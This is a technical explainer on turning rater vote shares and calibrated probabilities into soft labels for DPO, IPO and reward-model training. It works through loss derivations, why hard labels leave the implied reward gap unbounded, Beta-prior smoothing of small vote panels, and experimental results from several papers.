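# Soft preference targets from rater vote shares and calibrated probabilities

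## What is a soft preference target, and how is it used in training?

A soft preference target is a number between 0 and 1 that labels a comparison between two responses. Developers usually train a chat model first on large amounts of text and later on preferences. In the later stage, raters, who may be people or other models, read a prompt with two candidate responses and say which is better. Training then makes responses like the preferred ones more probable. Most methods store each comparison as a hard label, 1 if response 1 wins and 0 if it loses. A soft target, written q, replaces the hard label with an estimate of the true preference probability p*, the chance that a random member of the population of interest prefers response 1.

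*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) illustrates disagreement over length with two responses to a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. Response 1 says in 53 words that it depends on personal preference. Response 2 works through a numbered list of factors in 356 words. Suppose five raters compare the two and four pick Response 1. The natural soft target is the share who picked it, q = 4/5 = 0.8. The usual dataset instead stores a triple of the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, which would be the same if the vote had been 5–0 or 3–2, or if a single rater had picked Response 1.

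Reducing vote counts to wins can hide how large the margin was. *VPO* (Cho, Park and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a public forum post about halving the sugar in a cheesecake, where four of the comments received 101, 15, 14 and 9 votes. If only wins are recorded, 101 against 9 gets the same label as 15 against 14.

### From a preference to a loss

To train on comparisons, one needs a link between a preference and a number that a network can output. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, supplies it. It gives every response a single reward r and assumes that the probability of a preference depends only on the difference between two rewards:

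P(response 1 beats response 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function. Equal rewards give 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. In the other direction, a probability of 0.8 corresponds to a gap of log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, its log-odds. Chess ratings follow the same logic, with the difference in Elo points predicting how often one player beats another. The formula has no term for who is rating, so one reward per response has to serve everybody.

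In the older form of preference training, developers first fit a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with an added layer that outputs one number. Its loss on a pair is the cross-entropy −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the reward of the winner and r_l that of the loser. This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the recorded outcome. The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.13 when the winner's reward is higher by 2, and 0.02 when it is higher by 4. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model to increase the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. A setting called β scales the penalty.

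Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The method goes by the initials DPO. It starts from the fact that the penalised problem has a known solution: the best model gives each response its reference probability times exp(r/β), divided by a constant Z(x) that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

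r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model produces response y to prompt x, and π_ref is the same for the reference model. Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, far too many to add up in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the log-ratio difference m, and β times m is the implied reward gap h:

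m = log [π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − log [π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)]

h = βm

DPO replaces the reward model's gap with h, so the loss when response 1 wins is −log σ(h). If training starts from the reference model, m is initially zero for every pair, so the implied preference is 0.5 regardless of what the raters preferred.

β works as an exchange rate between probabilities and reward. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, gives β = 0.1. At that value an implied preference of 0.8 takes h = 1.39 and hence m = 13.9, which means that the odds between the two responses have moved by a factor of about a million. That sounds absurd until one remembers how long responses are. Meta's comparison data average 284 tokens (word pieces) per response, and a 5 percent rise in the probability of each token compounds to roughly that factor.

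The soft-target loss mixes the losses for the two possible outcomes in proportion to q:

L = −q log σ(h) − (1 − q) log σ(−h)

With q = 1, the second term vanishes and the ordinary DPO loss remains. With q = 0, the loss is the ordinary DPO loss with the two responses swapped. The loss is lowest where σ(h) equals q. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses the same form for a reward model, with r₁ − r₂ in place of h. On the necklace pair, where q = 0.8, a gap of h = 4 gives a loss of 0.82, compared with 0.02 under a hard label, because the soft target puts a fifth of the weight on an outcome to which the model gives a probability of only 2 percent.

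Training ordinary DPO on the five votes separately gives the same loss, up to a constant factor. Four votes each contribute −log σ(h) and one contributes −log σ(−h), which adds up to exactly five times the soft-target loss at q = 0.8. Similarly, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) show in *Same Target, Different Basins* that randomly drawing one vote per example at the start of each pass through the data optimises the same expected objective as the soft label. They tested this on CIFAR-10H, an image dataset with many human labels per picture. Hard votes and soft labels did equally well when the full vote distribution was available, and hard votes did better when each picture had only a few votes. So collapsing the votes into a majority label loses information, but using hard labels does not in itself do so.

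A model trained on every vote may still fail to distinguish the pairs people dispute from those they agree on. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, once on majority labels and once with each vote as a separate training example, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs per dataset. On the MultiPref dataset, using all votes lowered the average probability that the model gave to the response it scored higher from 0.79 to 0.67 on pairs where the raters had agreed. But the models still predicted similar margins on disputed and agreed pairs. The extra votes seem to have made the models less confident overall without making them much better at identifying disputed pairs.

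### Where the fraction comes from

The most direct source of q is a vote share. MultiPref has four raters for each of its 10,000 pairs, and HelpSteer2 has three to five for each of its 12,000. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds soft labels from both datasets and from the newer HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, in sets of 8,000 to 40,000 pairs. With so few raters, the share can take only a few values, which for four forced choices are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

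A graded answer gives a fractional target even when only one person has rated the pair. Apple's technical report *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* uses hand-chosen targets of 0.95 for "significantly better", 0.85 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.65 for "negligibly better". Liu and colleagues also consider 0.75 for "slightly better", but they would tell raters in the instructions that this grade means 75 percent of the population prefers the response.

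That instruction addresses the problem that a grade normally reports how strongly one person feels, while p* measures how many people agree. If everyone finds response 1 slightly better, p* is 1 but the graded target is 0.75. Liu and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the grades for a pair average out to p* across the population. They compare this to Francis Galton's report of a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. The analogy doesn't establish that raters can guess a population's opinion as well as fairgoers guessed the ox's weight, which is an empirical question.

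When the rater is a model, the simplest method is to ask it the same question many times and take the share of answers that favor a given response. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines q as the average of M sampled binary labels, which can also come from M people. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) instead prompt a language model to name the preferred response, take its next-token probabilities for "1" and "2", and rescale them to sum to one. Because the order of presentation can sway the model, they run every pair in both orders and average the results. A response that gets 0.9 when shown first and 0.5 when shown second has q = 0.7. An existing reward model can also supply q, since the sigmoid of the difference between its scores for the two responses is a Bradley–Terry probability.

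These numbers primarily describe a model's preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats them as a proxy for the human comparison probability and warns that bias or overconfidence in the proxy can distort the training objective. Such a q can be taken at face value only if it is calibrated, meaning that people prefer the favored response in about 70 percent of the pairs given 0.7.

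### Why raters split

Even a perfectly measured share of 0.8 doesn't show why the raters disagreed. In the necklace example, everyone who reads both responses properly might prefer the short one, but the raters are tired and two answers in five are coin flips. The short response then gets 60 percent of the votes on its merits and another 20 percent by luck, so carelessness alone has produced q = 0.8. The pair could also be a close call, with each rater picking the short response on four days out of five. Or four people in five might always want a brief answer, while the fifth always wants the full list.

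These cases call for different labels. If carelessness caused the split, the label should be closer to 1 than to 0.8. If the choice was close, 0.8 is a fair estimate of the odds. If tastes differ, 0.8 correctly describes the population but not any individual rater, since each has a settled preference. One vote per person isn't enough to tell these cases apart, but asking the same people again would help, because settled tastes give stable answers, while answers from slips and close calls can flip.

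There is evidence for all of these causes. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of disagreement among raters of language data, cites a study in which raters gave inconsistent responses around 25 percent of the time across four tasks. It also collects findings of stable differences between individuals and between groups, and separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model could in principle learn.

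In preference data, Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs. They sorted samples of these pairs by hand, allowing several causes per pair. Differences over length contributed to the disagreement in 38 percent of the MultiPref sample and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 sample, and an underspecified prompt contributed in about a fifth of each. Errors in the responses, which some raters may miss or weigh differently, contributed in 14 and 24 percent, respectively. They conclude that disagreement comes mostly from raters' individual preferences and less from rater error.

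That is probably right for the disputes they examined, but it is weaker as a general estimate. The samples were small, with 100 pairs per dataset to develop the categories and 50 more to check them, and the three people who checked them agreed only moderately. Their definition of a diverging pair also excludes cases where every rater reported a tie or only a slight preference, which would leave out many close calls.

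### From half-points for ties to stored wins

Fractional labels appeared early in modern preference training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed raters pairs of short clips of simulated robots and Atari games. A rater could pick one clip, call the two equal or decline to compare them. They stored each answer as a distribution over the two clips, with all the weight on the winner or half on each clip for a tie, and left out the pairs that raters declined to compare. The loss was the soft-target cross-entropy given above. They also assumed that a rater answers at random 10 percent of the time, however obvious the pair. They applied this adjustment to the predicted probability, not the label, so the prediction becomes 0.9 σ(r₁ − r₂) + 0.05 and stays between 0.05 and 0.95.

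Later work mostly kept only which response won. The standard DPO dataset consists of pairs of winning and losing responses, and Zhang and colleagues describe majority voting as the usual way to combine several raters' judgments. Before their work, the public versions of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 contained only the raters' combined judgments, and HelpSteer2 had excluded pairs with high disagreement. Cho and colleagues similarly complain that dataset builders usually record vote counts but training methods seldom use them.

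Training has also made only partial use of graded answers. Meta collected four grades of preference for *Llama 2* (2023) and used them to set a margin in the reward-model loss, so that a stronger grade required a larger reward gap. For Llama 3 it again collected four grades, but trained only on the pairs marked "significantly better" or "better". This filter makes some sense with hard labels, because recording a near-tie as a full win is very misleading. Liu and colleagues object that it wastes raters' work and erases the difference between the two remaining grades. In their experiments, reward models trained on finer grades were more accurate, both on data like the training set and on other data. Including some tied pairs also helped, even with the number of samples held fixed.

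Apple's graded targets are an exception. Apple reports that its soft-label loss worked better than the Llama 2 margin, but the approach has not become the norm. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, which discusses data labelling in machine learning generally, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) still describe a single hard label per data point as the more common way to resolve disagreement.

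## Do fractional labels keep the implied reward gap bounded?

A label strictly between 0 and 1 gives a pair a finite best gap, and a label of 0 or 1 does not. The reason lies in the slope of the soft-target loss with respect to the implied reward gap h:

dL/dh = σ(h) − q

While the implied preference σ(h) is below q, the slope is negative and training raises h. Above q, training lowers it. The slope is zero where σ(h) = q, so the best gap for a single pair is the log-odds of its label:

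h = logit(q) = log(q/(1 − q))

Only one such point exists, because the second derivative, σ(h)(1 − σ(h)), is positive everywhere. At q = 1 the slope is σ(h) − 1, which is negative at every h, so a larger gap always lowers the loss. Dividing h by β gives the log-ratio difference m, the amount by which the model has to change.

| Soft target q | Best gap h | m at β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
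| 0.6 | 0.41 | 4.1 |
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 46 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |

The best gap h is sensitive to small errors in q when q is near 0 or 1. Raising q from 0.9 to 0.99 adds 2.40 to h, slightly more than raising it from 0.5 to 0.9. The result also depends on using q as the label. Geometric averaging instead uses q to scale the gap inside a hard-label loss, so it has no finite optimum of this kind.

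### Why hard labels are a problem

The drift penalty that β scales is the KL divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses drawn from the trained model. Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that this penalty constrains the model only weakly when preferences are nearly deterministic. If everyone prefers response 1 over response 2, the Bradley–Terry model needs an infinite reward difference to represent this. The optimal model then gives response 2 a probability of zero, whatever the value of β.

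Small samples of ratings are often unanimous, even though real preferences seldom are. Azar and colleagues give the example of a pair with p* = 0.8 whose few ratings all favor the same response. The estimated preference is then 1, and the optimum is the same as if p* were 1. With one rating per pair, the sample is always unanimous. Vote shares alone don't remove the problem, since three raters who agree also produce q = 1.

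Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, proved a version of this for a whole dataset. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model has a separate parameter for each response. Under these assumptions, every minimum of the DPO loss has an infinite odds ratio between winner and loser for any positive β. The assumptions are simplistic, but Fisch and colleagues argue that they are close to practice, because most pairs have one or a few ratings and the models have billions of parameters. According to them, β can slow the approach to the degenerate solution but can't change it. With a soft target, the solution is m = logit(q)/β, so doubling β halves m.

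The gap diverges slowly under hard labels. If gradient descent acted directly on h, the slope would shrink roughly as e^(−h) and h would grow only as the logarithm of the number of steps, so ten times as many steps would add about 2.3 to h. Every real run therefore stops at a finite gap, but the size of that gap depends on the learning rate and the stopping time, not on how strongly people preferred the response.

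The optimal reward gap is also infinite for a separate reward model trained only on hard labels. Azar and colleagues suggest that the older two-stage method is still more robust because developers regularise the reward model, which makes it underfit the labels. The language model then trains against finite rewards. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection.

### From one pair to shared parameters

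The derivation above treats h as a free number for each pair, but in a real model all the gaps depend on the same parameters. A linear model shows why the bound still holds. Suppose the gap for pair i is θ·dᵢ, where θ is the vector of shared parameters and dᵢ describes how the two responses differ.

As θ moves ever further in a fixed direction, the loss stays constant if no pair's gap changes. Otherwise, at least one gap h goes to plus or minus infinity. That pair's loss then grows roughly as (1 − q)h if h is positive and as q|h| if h is negative, and both weights are positive when q is strictly between 0 and 1. The other pairs can't offset this growth, because no pair's loss can fall below zero. So the total loss eventually rises in every direction that changes any gap. Since it is also convex, it has a minimum at which all the gaps are finite.

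With hard labels, one of the two weights is zero. If moving the parameters in some direction widens every winner's lead over its loser, the total loss keeps falling toward zero and never reaches a minimum. Contradictory hard labels can prevent this, as when a 4–1 vote is stored as five separate examples.

Neural networks aren't linear in their parameters, so the convexity argument doesn't apply to them, but a looser bound does. If every label lies between 0.1 and 0.9, each pair's loss is at least 0.1|h|, where h is the implied reward gap. Training that starts from the reference model begins with h = 0 for every pair and an average loss of 0.69. As long as the average loss stays at or below that level, the average of |h| cannot exceed 6.9, whatever the architecture, though individual pairs can be well above the average.

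### When the gap exceeds the pair's own log-odds

Because pairs share parameters, a pair's reward gap also may not end at its own logit(q). Suppose nine people in ten rank three responses A, B, C, and the tenth ranks them C, B, A. Then A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.9. Taken alone, each pair would have a best gap of 2.20.

Rewards cannot satisfy all three labels, because gaps add up. If A leads B by 2.20 and B leads C by 2.20, then A leads C by 4.39, which corresponds to a probability of 0.988. Training has to compromise. By symmetry, the two neighbouring gaps are equal, so call each of them a, which makes the gap between A and C equal to 2a. The total slope with respect to a is

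2(σ(a) − 0.9) + 2(σ(2a) − 0.9)

The first term has a factor of 2 because two pairs have gap a, and the second has one because the A–C gap grows twice as fast as a. Setting the slope to zero gives σ(a) + σ(2a) = 1.8, so a ≈ 1.63 and the fitted gap between A and C is about 3.27. The model implies probabilities of 0.84 for the neighbouring pairs and 0.96 for A against C, although the correct probability is 0.9 for all three. At β = 0.1, m for A and C is 33, not the 22 in the table.

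The overshoot is worse if A and C never appear together in the data. The neighbouring pairs then match their targets exactly, and the unseen pair has the full gap of 4.39. Each further response in the chain adds another 2.20, so the first of ten responses would lead the last by 19.8. All these gaps are finite, but the labels on individual pairs do not cap them. The long gaps would be correct if the Bradley–Terry model were true of the population, but in this example it isn't, and no labels on the neighbouring pairs would reveal that.

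### What the bound does not cover

The soft-target loss depends on the model only through m, which is a difference between two log-ratios. It therefore does not determine how large the two responses' probabilities are, or the probabilities of any other responses.

*C2-DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that minimizing a soft-label loss fixes only the ratio between the two responses' probabilities. In an example adapted from the paper, the reference model gives the preferred response a probability of 0.02 and the other 0.01. With β = 1 and q = 10/11, the loss is lowest when the implied reward gap is log 10, which means the odds must rise from 2:1 to 20:1. Probabilities of 0.4 and 0.02 give those odds, as do 0.004 and 0.0002. The loss is the same for both pairs, even though the second makes both responses less likely than they were under the reference model, the preferred one by a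 factor of five.

The loss also does not depend on where the remaining 99.6 percent of the probability goes. If it spreads over the other responses in their original proportions, the KL divergence from the reference model is about 0.02. If it all goes to one response that the reference model produces once in a million times, the divergence is about 13.7. A bounded gap therefore does not limit how far the trained model can move from the reference model overall.

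This freedom matters in practice because DPO tends to push both probabilities down. Asadi and colleagues offer an explanation by showing that the DPO loss also follows from a different starting problem, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. The ordinary KL divergence covers all responses, including those whose probabilities must rise when others fall, so it can't be negative. The restricted penalty becomes negative when both responses in a pair lose probability. At the optimum of the restricted problem, a training response keeps at most 1/e, or 37 percent, of its reference probability whenever some response outside the data has at least as high a reward. That condition usually holds when a prompt has only two training responses. The result describes what is optimal under one derivation of the DPO loss, and doesn't prove that every DPO run behaves this way.

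Their experiment with the open model Zephyr-7B fits the explanation. During DPO training, the sum of the two log-ratios dropped sharply. But they found that a larger β led to a smaller KL divergence, which they estimated by sampling 32 responses to each test prompt. So β seems to limit the model's overall drift, even though the loss doesn't enforce a limit. Asadi and colleagues think training provides little incentive to move probability to responses very unlike those in the data.

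The nearby responses that gain probability need not be good. Fisch and colleagues analysed a toy language model that ignores word order, and showed that DPO moves probability from the preferred response to strings that repeat whichever word most distinguishes that response from the rejected one. More generally, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) warn in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that a model trained on a fixed dataset can have a low training loss while producing bad responses that nobody has compared. They suggest regularising toward the reference model or collecting comparisons of the model's own current responses.

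A soft target might reduce the drift indirectly, since the push on a pair fades as its gap approaches logit(q). It doesn't restore probability that the pair has already lost. The remedy in *C2-DPO* is to add a penalty on the square of the sum of the two log-ratios:

λ (log [π(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] + log [π(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)])²

Here λ sets the penalty's strength. If the sum is zero and a soft target sets the difference at 22, the preferred response's log-probability rises by 11 and the other's falls by 11. Asadi and colleagues added the penalty to DPO with hard labels, using two datasets and three starting models of up to 13 billion parameters. DPO with the penalty beat plain DPO on MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn questions graded by GPT-4. These experiments don't test the penalty with soft targets, though combining them seems natural because the penalty acts on the sum and the soft target on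 the difference.

A finite gap also doesn't guarantee that the preferred response becomes the more probable one. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) makes this point about ordinary DPO, where a model can have a low loss and still rank the loser higher if the reference model disfavored the winner. Suppose the winner's reference log-probability is lower by 30, which can easily happen when the winner is much longer. A soft target of 0.9 at β = 0.1 makes up 22 of that, leaving the loser about 3,000 times more probable. Under a hard label, m would keep growing and eventually reverse the order, but under the soft target it stops at 22. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the KL-penalised solution multiplies reference probabilities by a reward factor and so preserves some of the reference model's preferences. But h therefore measures a change from the reference model, not the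 final ranking.

### IPO has a finite target even at q = 1

Azar and colleagues traced the trouble with hard labels to the log-odds function. They consider objectives that average an increasing function of the responses' win probabilities and subtract the KL penalty. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, using the log-odds as that function gives the same solution as DPO. On the log-odds scale, raising a win probability from 0.99 to 0.999 counts as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91. Their method, identity preference optimization (IPO), replaces the log-odds with the identity function, so every percentage point counts equally and the function's value never exceeds 1.

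In practice, IPO fits m by squared error. For a hard label the target is 1/(2τ), where τ is IPO's regularization setting and plays the part that β plays in DPO. If a share q of the votes favors response 1, the average squared error is lowest at

m = (2q − 1)/(2τ)

Cho and colleagues use this idea for a vote-based version of IPO. At τ = 0.1, the target is 4 for q = 0.9, 4.9 for q = 0.99 and 5 for a unanimous vote. The corresponding values for soft-target DPO at β = 0.1 are 22, 46 and infinity.

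Papers differ in the target they set and the quantity it applies to, so their settings aren't directly comparable. Azar and colleagues and Calandriello and colleagues set the target for m to 1/(2τ), the convention used here. Fisch and colleagues set it to 1/τ, which is twice as large. Cho and colleagues give 1/(2β) as the target for a reward difference that already contains β. Read literally, that makes the target for m equal to 1/(2β²), which is 50 at β = 0.1, rather than the 5 that 1/(2β) would give.

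Azar and colleagues illustrate the difference between DPO and IPO with a problem that has only two possible responses. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and everyone prefers response 1. DPO ends up giving response 1 a probability of 1 at any β. IPO uses each response's win rate against a random draw from the two, counting a draw of the same response as half a win. Response 1 therefore has a win rate of 0.75, and response 2 has 0.25. The target for m is the difference, 0.5, divided by τ, so the probability of response 1 is σ(0.5/τ). This is 0.51 at τ = 10, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.993 at τ = 0.1.

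Soft-target DPO lies in between. With q = 0.9 in the same problem, β affects the result again: the probability of response 1 is 0.55 at β = 10 and 0.9 at β = 1. But at β = 0.1 the probability is within 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ of 1, which is effectively the deterministic answer that Azar and colleagues wanted to avoid. Language models have far more than two possible responses, so these numbers don't carry over directly, but they illustrate that a finite target does little to prevent near-deterministic answers when β is small.

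Azar and colleagues also ran DPO and IPO on sampled preferences among three responses, where the first beat the other two and the second beat the third. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put essentially all the probability on the first response at every regularization strength τ they tried. IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference model as τ increased. These are tiny problems, and Azar and colleagues left tests on language models to future work.

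IPO bounds the implied reward gap it targets, but σ(h) then no longer estimates the share of people who prefer a response. If τ = β, IPO's target in units of implied reward is h = q − 0.5. A label of 0.9 gives an implied preference of 0.60, and even a label of 1 gives only 0.62. Asadi and colleagues describe ordinary IPO as training with a soft label of 0.62 on every pair. Part of this discrepancy is due to scale. With τ = β/4, IPO's targets nearly match the log-odds for labels close to 0.5, and the ceiling on the implied preference rises to 0.88. But the targets are still linear in q, whereas the log-odds grow without limit as q approaches 1. Soft-target DPO is therefore better for reproducing population shares, while IPO is safer when some labels are falsely unanimous.

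IPO can also leave the probability of responses outside the data unconstrained. Azar and colleagues give an example with three responses where the dataset compares only two. Any model with the right probability ratio between those two minimises the IPO loss, however much probability it gives the third. Their proof that the solution is unique requires the data to cover every response the reference model can produce.

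The two losses also settle conflicts between pairs in a similar way. Fisch and colleagues showed that when IPO is trained on three ranked responses with hard labels for only the neighbouring pairs, the gap from top to bottom is twice the target for a single pair. Adding a label that the top response beats the bottom one shrinks the gap to 4/3 of the target. They regard this as a defect, since an extra win for the top response ought to increase confidence in it. With the soft targets above, labelling the outer pair likewise reduced its gap from 4.39 to 3.27. That reduction is reasonable, because a share of 0.9 is evidence that the chain of neighbouring pairs had exaggerated the top response's lead. The objection is much stronger for hard labels, since a single win gives no information about the size of the lead.

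### Margins during training

Cho and colleagues tracked the implied reward gap while training LLaMA 7B, an early Meta model, on votes from public forums. They trained it with DPO, IPO and the vote-based version of each, using β = 0.1 and a single pass through the data. The gap, also called the reward margin and written h here, is the implied reward of the preferred response minus that of the other.

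DPO's margin kept growing, while vote-based DPO's levelled off. Both vote-based methods also had smaller margins than the methods they modified. The log-odds formula predicts this, since the vote-based labels are always strictly between 0 and 1. The vote-based methods add one vote to each side before taking the share, so the cheesecake comments with 101 and 9 votes have a target gap of log(102/10) = 2.32, and those with 15 and 14 votes have a gap of 0.06. Lopsided votes can still produce large targets. Two comments on another post in the same dataset had 6,018 and 21 votes, which gives a gap of 5.6.

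The comparison is fairly clean because the runs share a model, a dataset and a value of β. But it covers only one model and one pass through the data, and a curve that is still rising at the end of a run doesn't prove that it would rise forever. The evidence for that comes from the derivation. A flat average could also hide pairs whose margins are still moving in opposite directions. And because the margin is a difference, the curves would look the same whether the preferred responses were becoming more probable or both responses were becoming less probable.

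## How should a handful of votes become a probability?

Suppose 80 percent of the population prefers response 1 and three independent raters compare the pair. All three pick response 1 with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and response 2 with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so the panel is unanimous 52 percent of the time. A unanimous vote gives an infinite gap, as a hard label does. The other panels split two to one, which gives a gap of 0.69 in one direction or the other. None of the four possible results gives the correct gap of 1.39.

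Adding raters reduces the error slowly. Five raters would all agree on this pair 33 percent of the time, and ten would all agree 11 percent of the time. A ten-vote share still has a standard error of 0.13, and reducing that to 0.05 takes 64 votes. Most preference datasets have far fewer votes per comparison. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) trains on vote shares from any comparison with at least two raters, and two raters would agree on this pair 68 percent of the time. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) cites the shortage of raters as its reason for using a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, instead. Its test set has ten Gemini votes for each of 1,000 prompts.

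### Adding imaginary votes

One remedy is to start from a guess about p* before seeing any votes. Cho and colleagues use a Beta distribution, which gives each possible value p of the preference probability a density proportional to

p^(c−1) (1 − p)^(c−1)

The two exponents are equal because the order of the responses is arbitrary. With c = 1, every value of p is equally likely. A larger c concentrates the guess around 0.5, and a smaller c pushes it toward 0 and 1.

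If v₁ raters pick response 1 and v₂ pick response 2, the likelihood of those votes is proportional to p^v₁ (1 − p)^v₂. Multiplying it by the prior gives p^(v₁+c−1) (1 − p)^(v₂+c−1), which is another Beta distribution. Its mean is the soft target:

q = (v₁ + c) / (v₁ + v₂ + 2c)

The prior therefore acts like c imaginary votes for each response. The best gap becomes log((v₁ + c)/(v₂ + c)), which is finite for any positive c. After n unanimous votes it is log(1 + n/c), so three votes with c = 1 give log 4 = 1.39 and a soft target of 0.8.

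| Unanimous votes n | Gap at c = 0.3 | Gap at c = 1 | Gap at c = 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.47 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 2.40 | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 3.54 | 2.40 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 5.81 | 4.62 | 2.40 |

Cho and colleagues use the mean of the distribution because it minimises the expected squared error. They considered drawing a new value from the distribution at each training step, but preferred the mean for stability. Both options give the same average loss because the soft-target loss is linear in q.

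With many votes, the prior hardly matters. In the three examples in *VPO*, setting c = 1 moves the label from 0.918 to 0.911 for 101 votes against 9, from 0.517 to 0.516 for 15 against 14, and from 0.609 to 0.600 for 14 against 9. Cho and colleagues attribute the moderate label for 14 against 9 to the small number of votes, but nearly all of the moderation comes from using the vote share as the label instead of giving the winner a label of 1. The prior has a much larger effect on a panel of three, where it moves a unanimous label from 1 to 0.8 and a two-to-one label from 0.67 to 0.6.

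The right value of c depends on how often raters agree, which can be estimated from the votes. Under a Beta prior, three independent raters are unanimous with probability (c + 2)/(4c + 2), which is 0.5 at c = 1. If 70 percent of the three-rater panels in a dataset are unanimous, then c = 1/3 fits better, and a unanimous panel gets a label of 0.91 and a gap of 2.30. This calculation treats the votes as independent, so a bias that the raters share would look like genuine consensus.

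### VPO's win rates

Cho and colleagues tested these labels in DPO and IPO with β = 0.1 and c = 1. They trained two open models, Pythia 2.8B and LLaMA 7B, on pairs of Reddit comments from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. They also trained Pythia on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had scored each response from 1 to 10. GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model's answers with those of its starting model. The prompts came from the training domain (360 for Reddit, 500 for UltraFeedback) and from AlpacaFarm, a set of 805 general instructions. The table gives win rates in percent, with the reported errors.

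| Model and training data | Test prompts | DPO | Vote-based DPO | IPO | Vote-based IPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia, Reddit | Reddit | 52.9 ± 2.0 | 53.4 ± 2.1 | 50.9 ± 2.1 | 54.8 ± 2.1 |
| Pythia, Reddit | AlpacaFarm | 55.9 ± 1.5 | 57.1 ± 1.5 | 56.4 ± 1.5 | 56.5 ± 1.5 |
| LLaMA, Reddit | Reddit | 42.1 ± 2.2 | 51.8 ± 2.2 | 48.8 ± 2.3 | 49.6 ± 2.3 |
| LLaMA, Reddit | AlpacaFarm | 32.7 ± 1.5 | 55.4 ± 1.6 | 51.9 ± 1.6 | 51.7 ± 1.5 |
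| Pythia, UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 50.1 ± 1.9 | 57.4 ± 1.9 | 53.7 ± 1.8 | 54.3 ± 1.8 |
| Pythia, UltraFeedback | AlpacaFarm | 53.9 ± 1.5 | 56.9 ± 1.5 | 50.9 ± 1.5 | 51.9 ± 1.5 |

The vote-based version is ahead in eleven of the twelve comparisons, but most of the leads are small relative to the errors. On LLaMA, however, vote-based DPO beats DPO by 23 points on AlpacaFarm. Ordinary DPO lost to its own starting model two times out of three there, so most of the gain comes from avoiding a failed run. This fits with the way vote-based DPO's margins level off. But ordinary IPO, which doesn't use vote counts, also avoided the failure, so having a finite target may explain more of the gain than the votes do.

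The UltraFeedback experiment uses scores instead of votes. Cho and colleagues treat a score s as 2^s votes, so a 9 counts as 512 votes and a 7 as 128. Each point of difference adds 0.69 to the log of the vote ratio. This makes it a Bradley–Terry model with a fixed scale, where a two-point lead means a preference of about 0.8. With counts this large, the prior has almost no effect. The 500 UltraFeedback test prompts also came from the training set. On AlpacaFarm, when the comparison controls for length, DPO scores 58.1 and vote-based DPO scores 56.6.

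The lengths of the models' answers show that the labels changed what the models learned. Preferred responses with a large voting gap were longer than those with a small gap in the Reddit data, but shorter in UltraFeedback. Vote-based training likewise made Pythia's answers longer on Reddit and shorter on UltraFeedback, where vote-based DPO produced answers half as long as DPO's. We would expect this if the pairs with lopsided votes had more influence on training.

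Cho and colleagues also varied c for vote-based DPO on Pythia. The AlpacaFarm win rate was 49.1 at c = 0.3, 57.1 at c = 1, 53.1 at c = 10, 48.3 at c = 30 and 50.5 at c = 100. The drop at 0.3 is hard to explain, because the labels barely differ from those at c = 1. Lowering c from 1 to 0.3 moves the label for a score of 101 against 9 from 0.911 to 0.916, and the label for 10 against 1 only from 0.85 to 0.89. An eight-point fall from such small changes suggests that results vary between training runs by more than the reported errors, which seem to cover only the choice of test prompts. That variation also weakens the case for c = 1, because Cho and colleagues used the same prompts to choose c and to measure the headline result.

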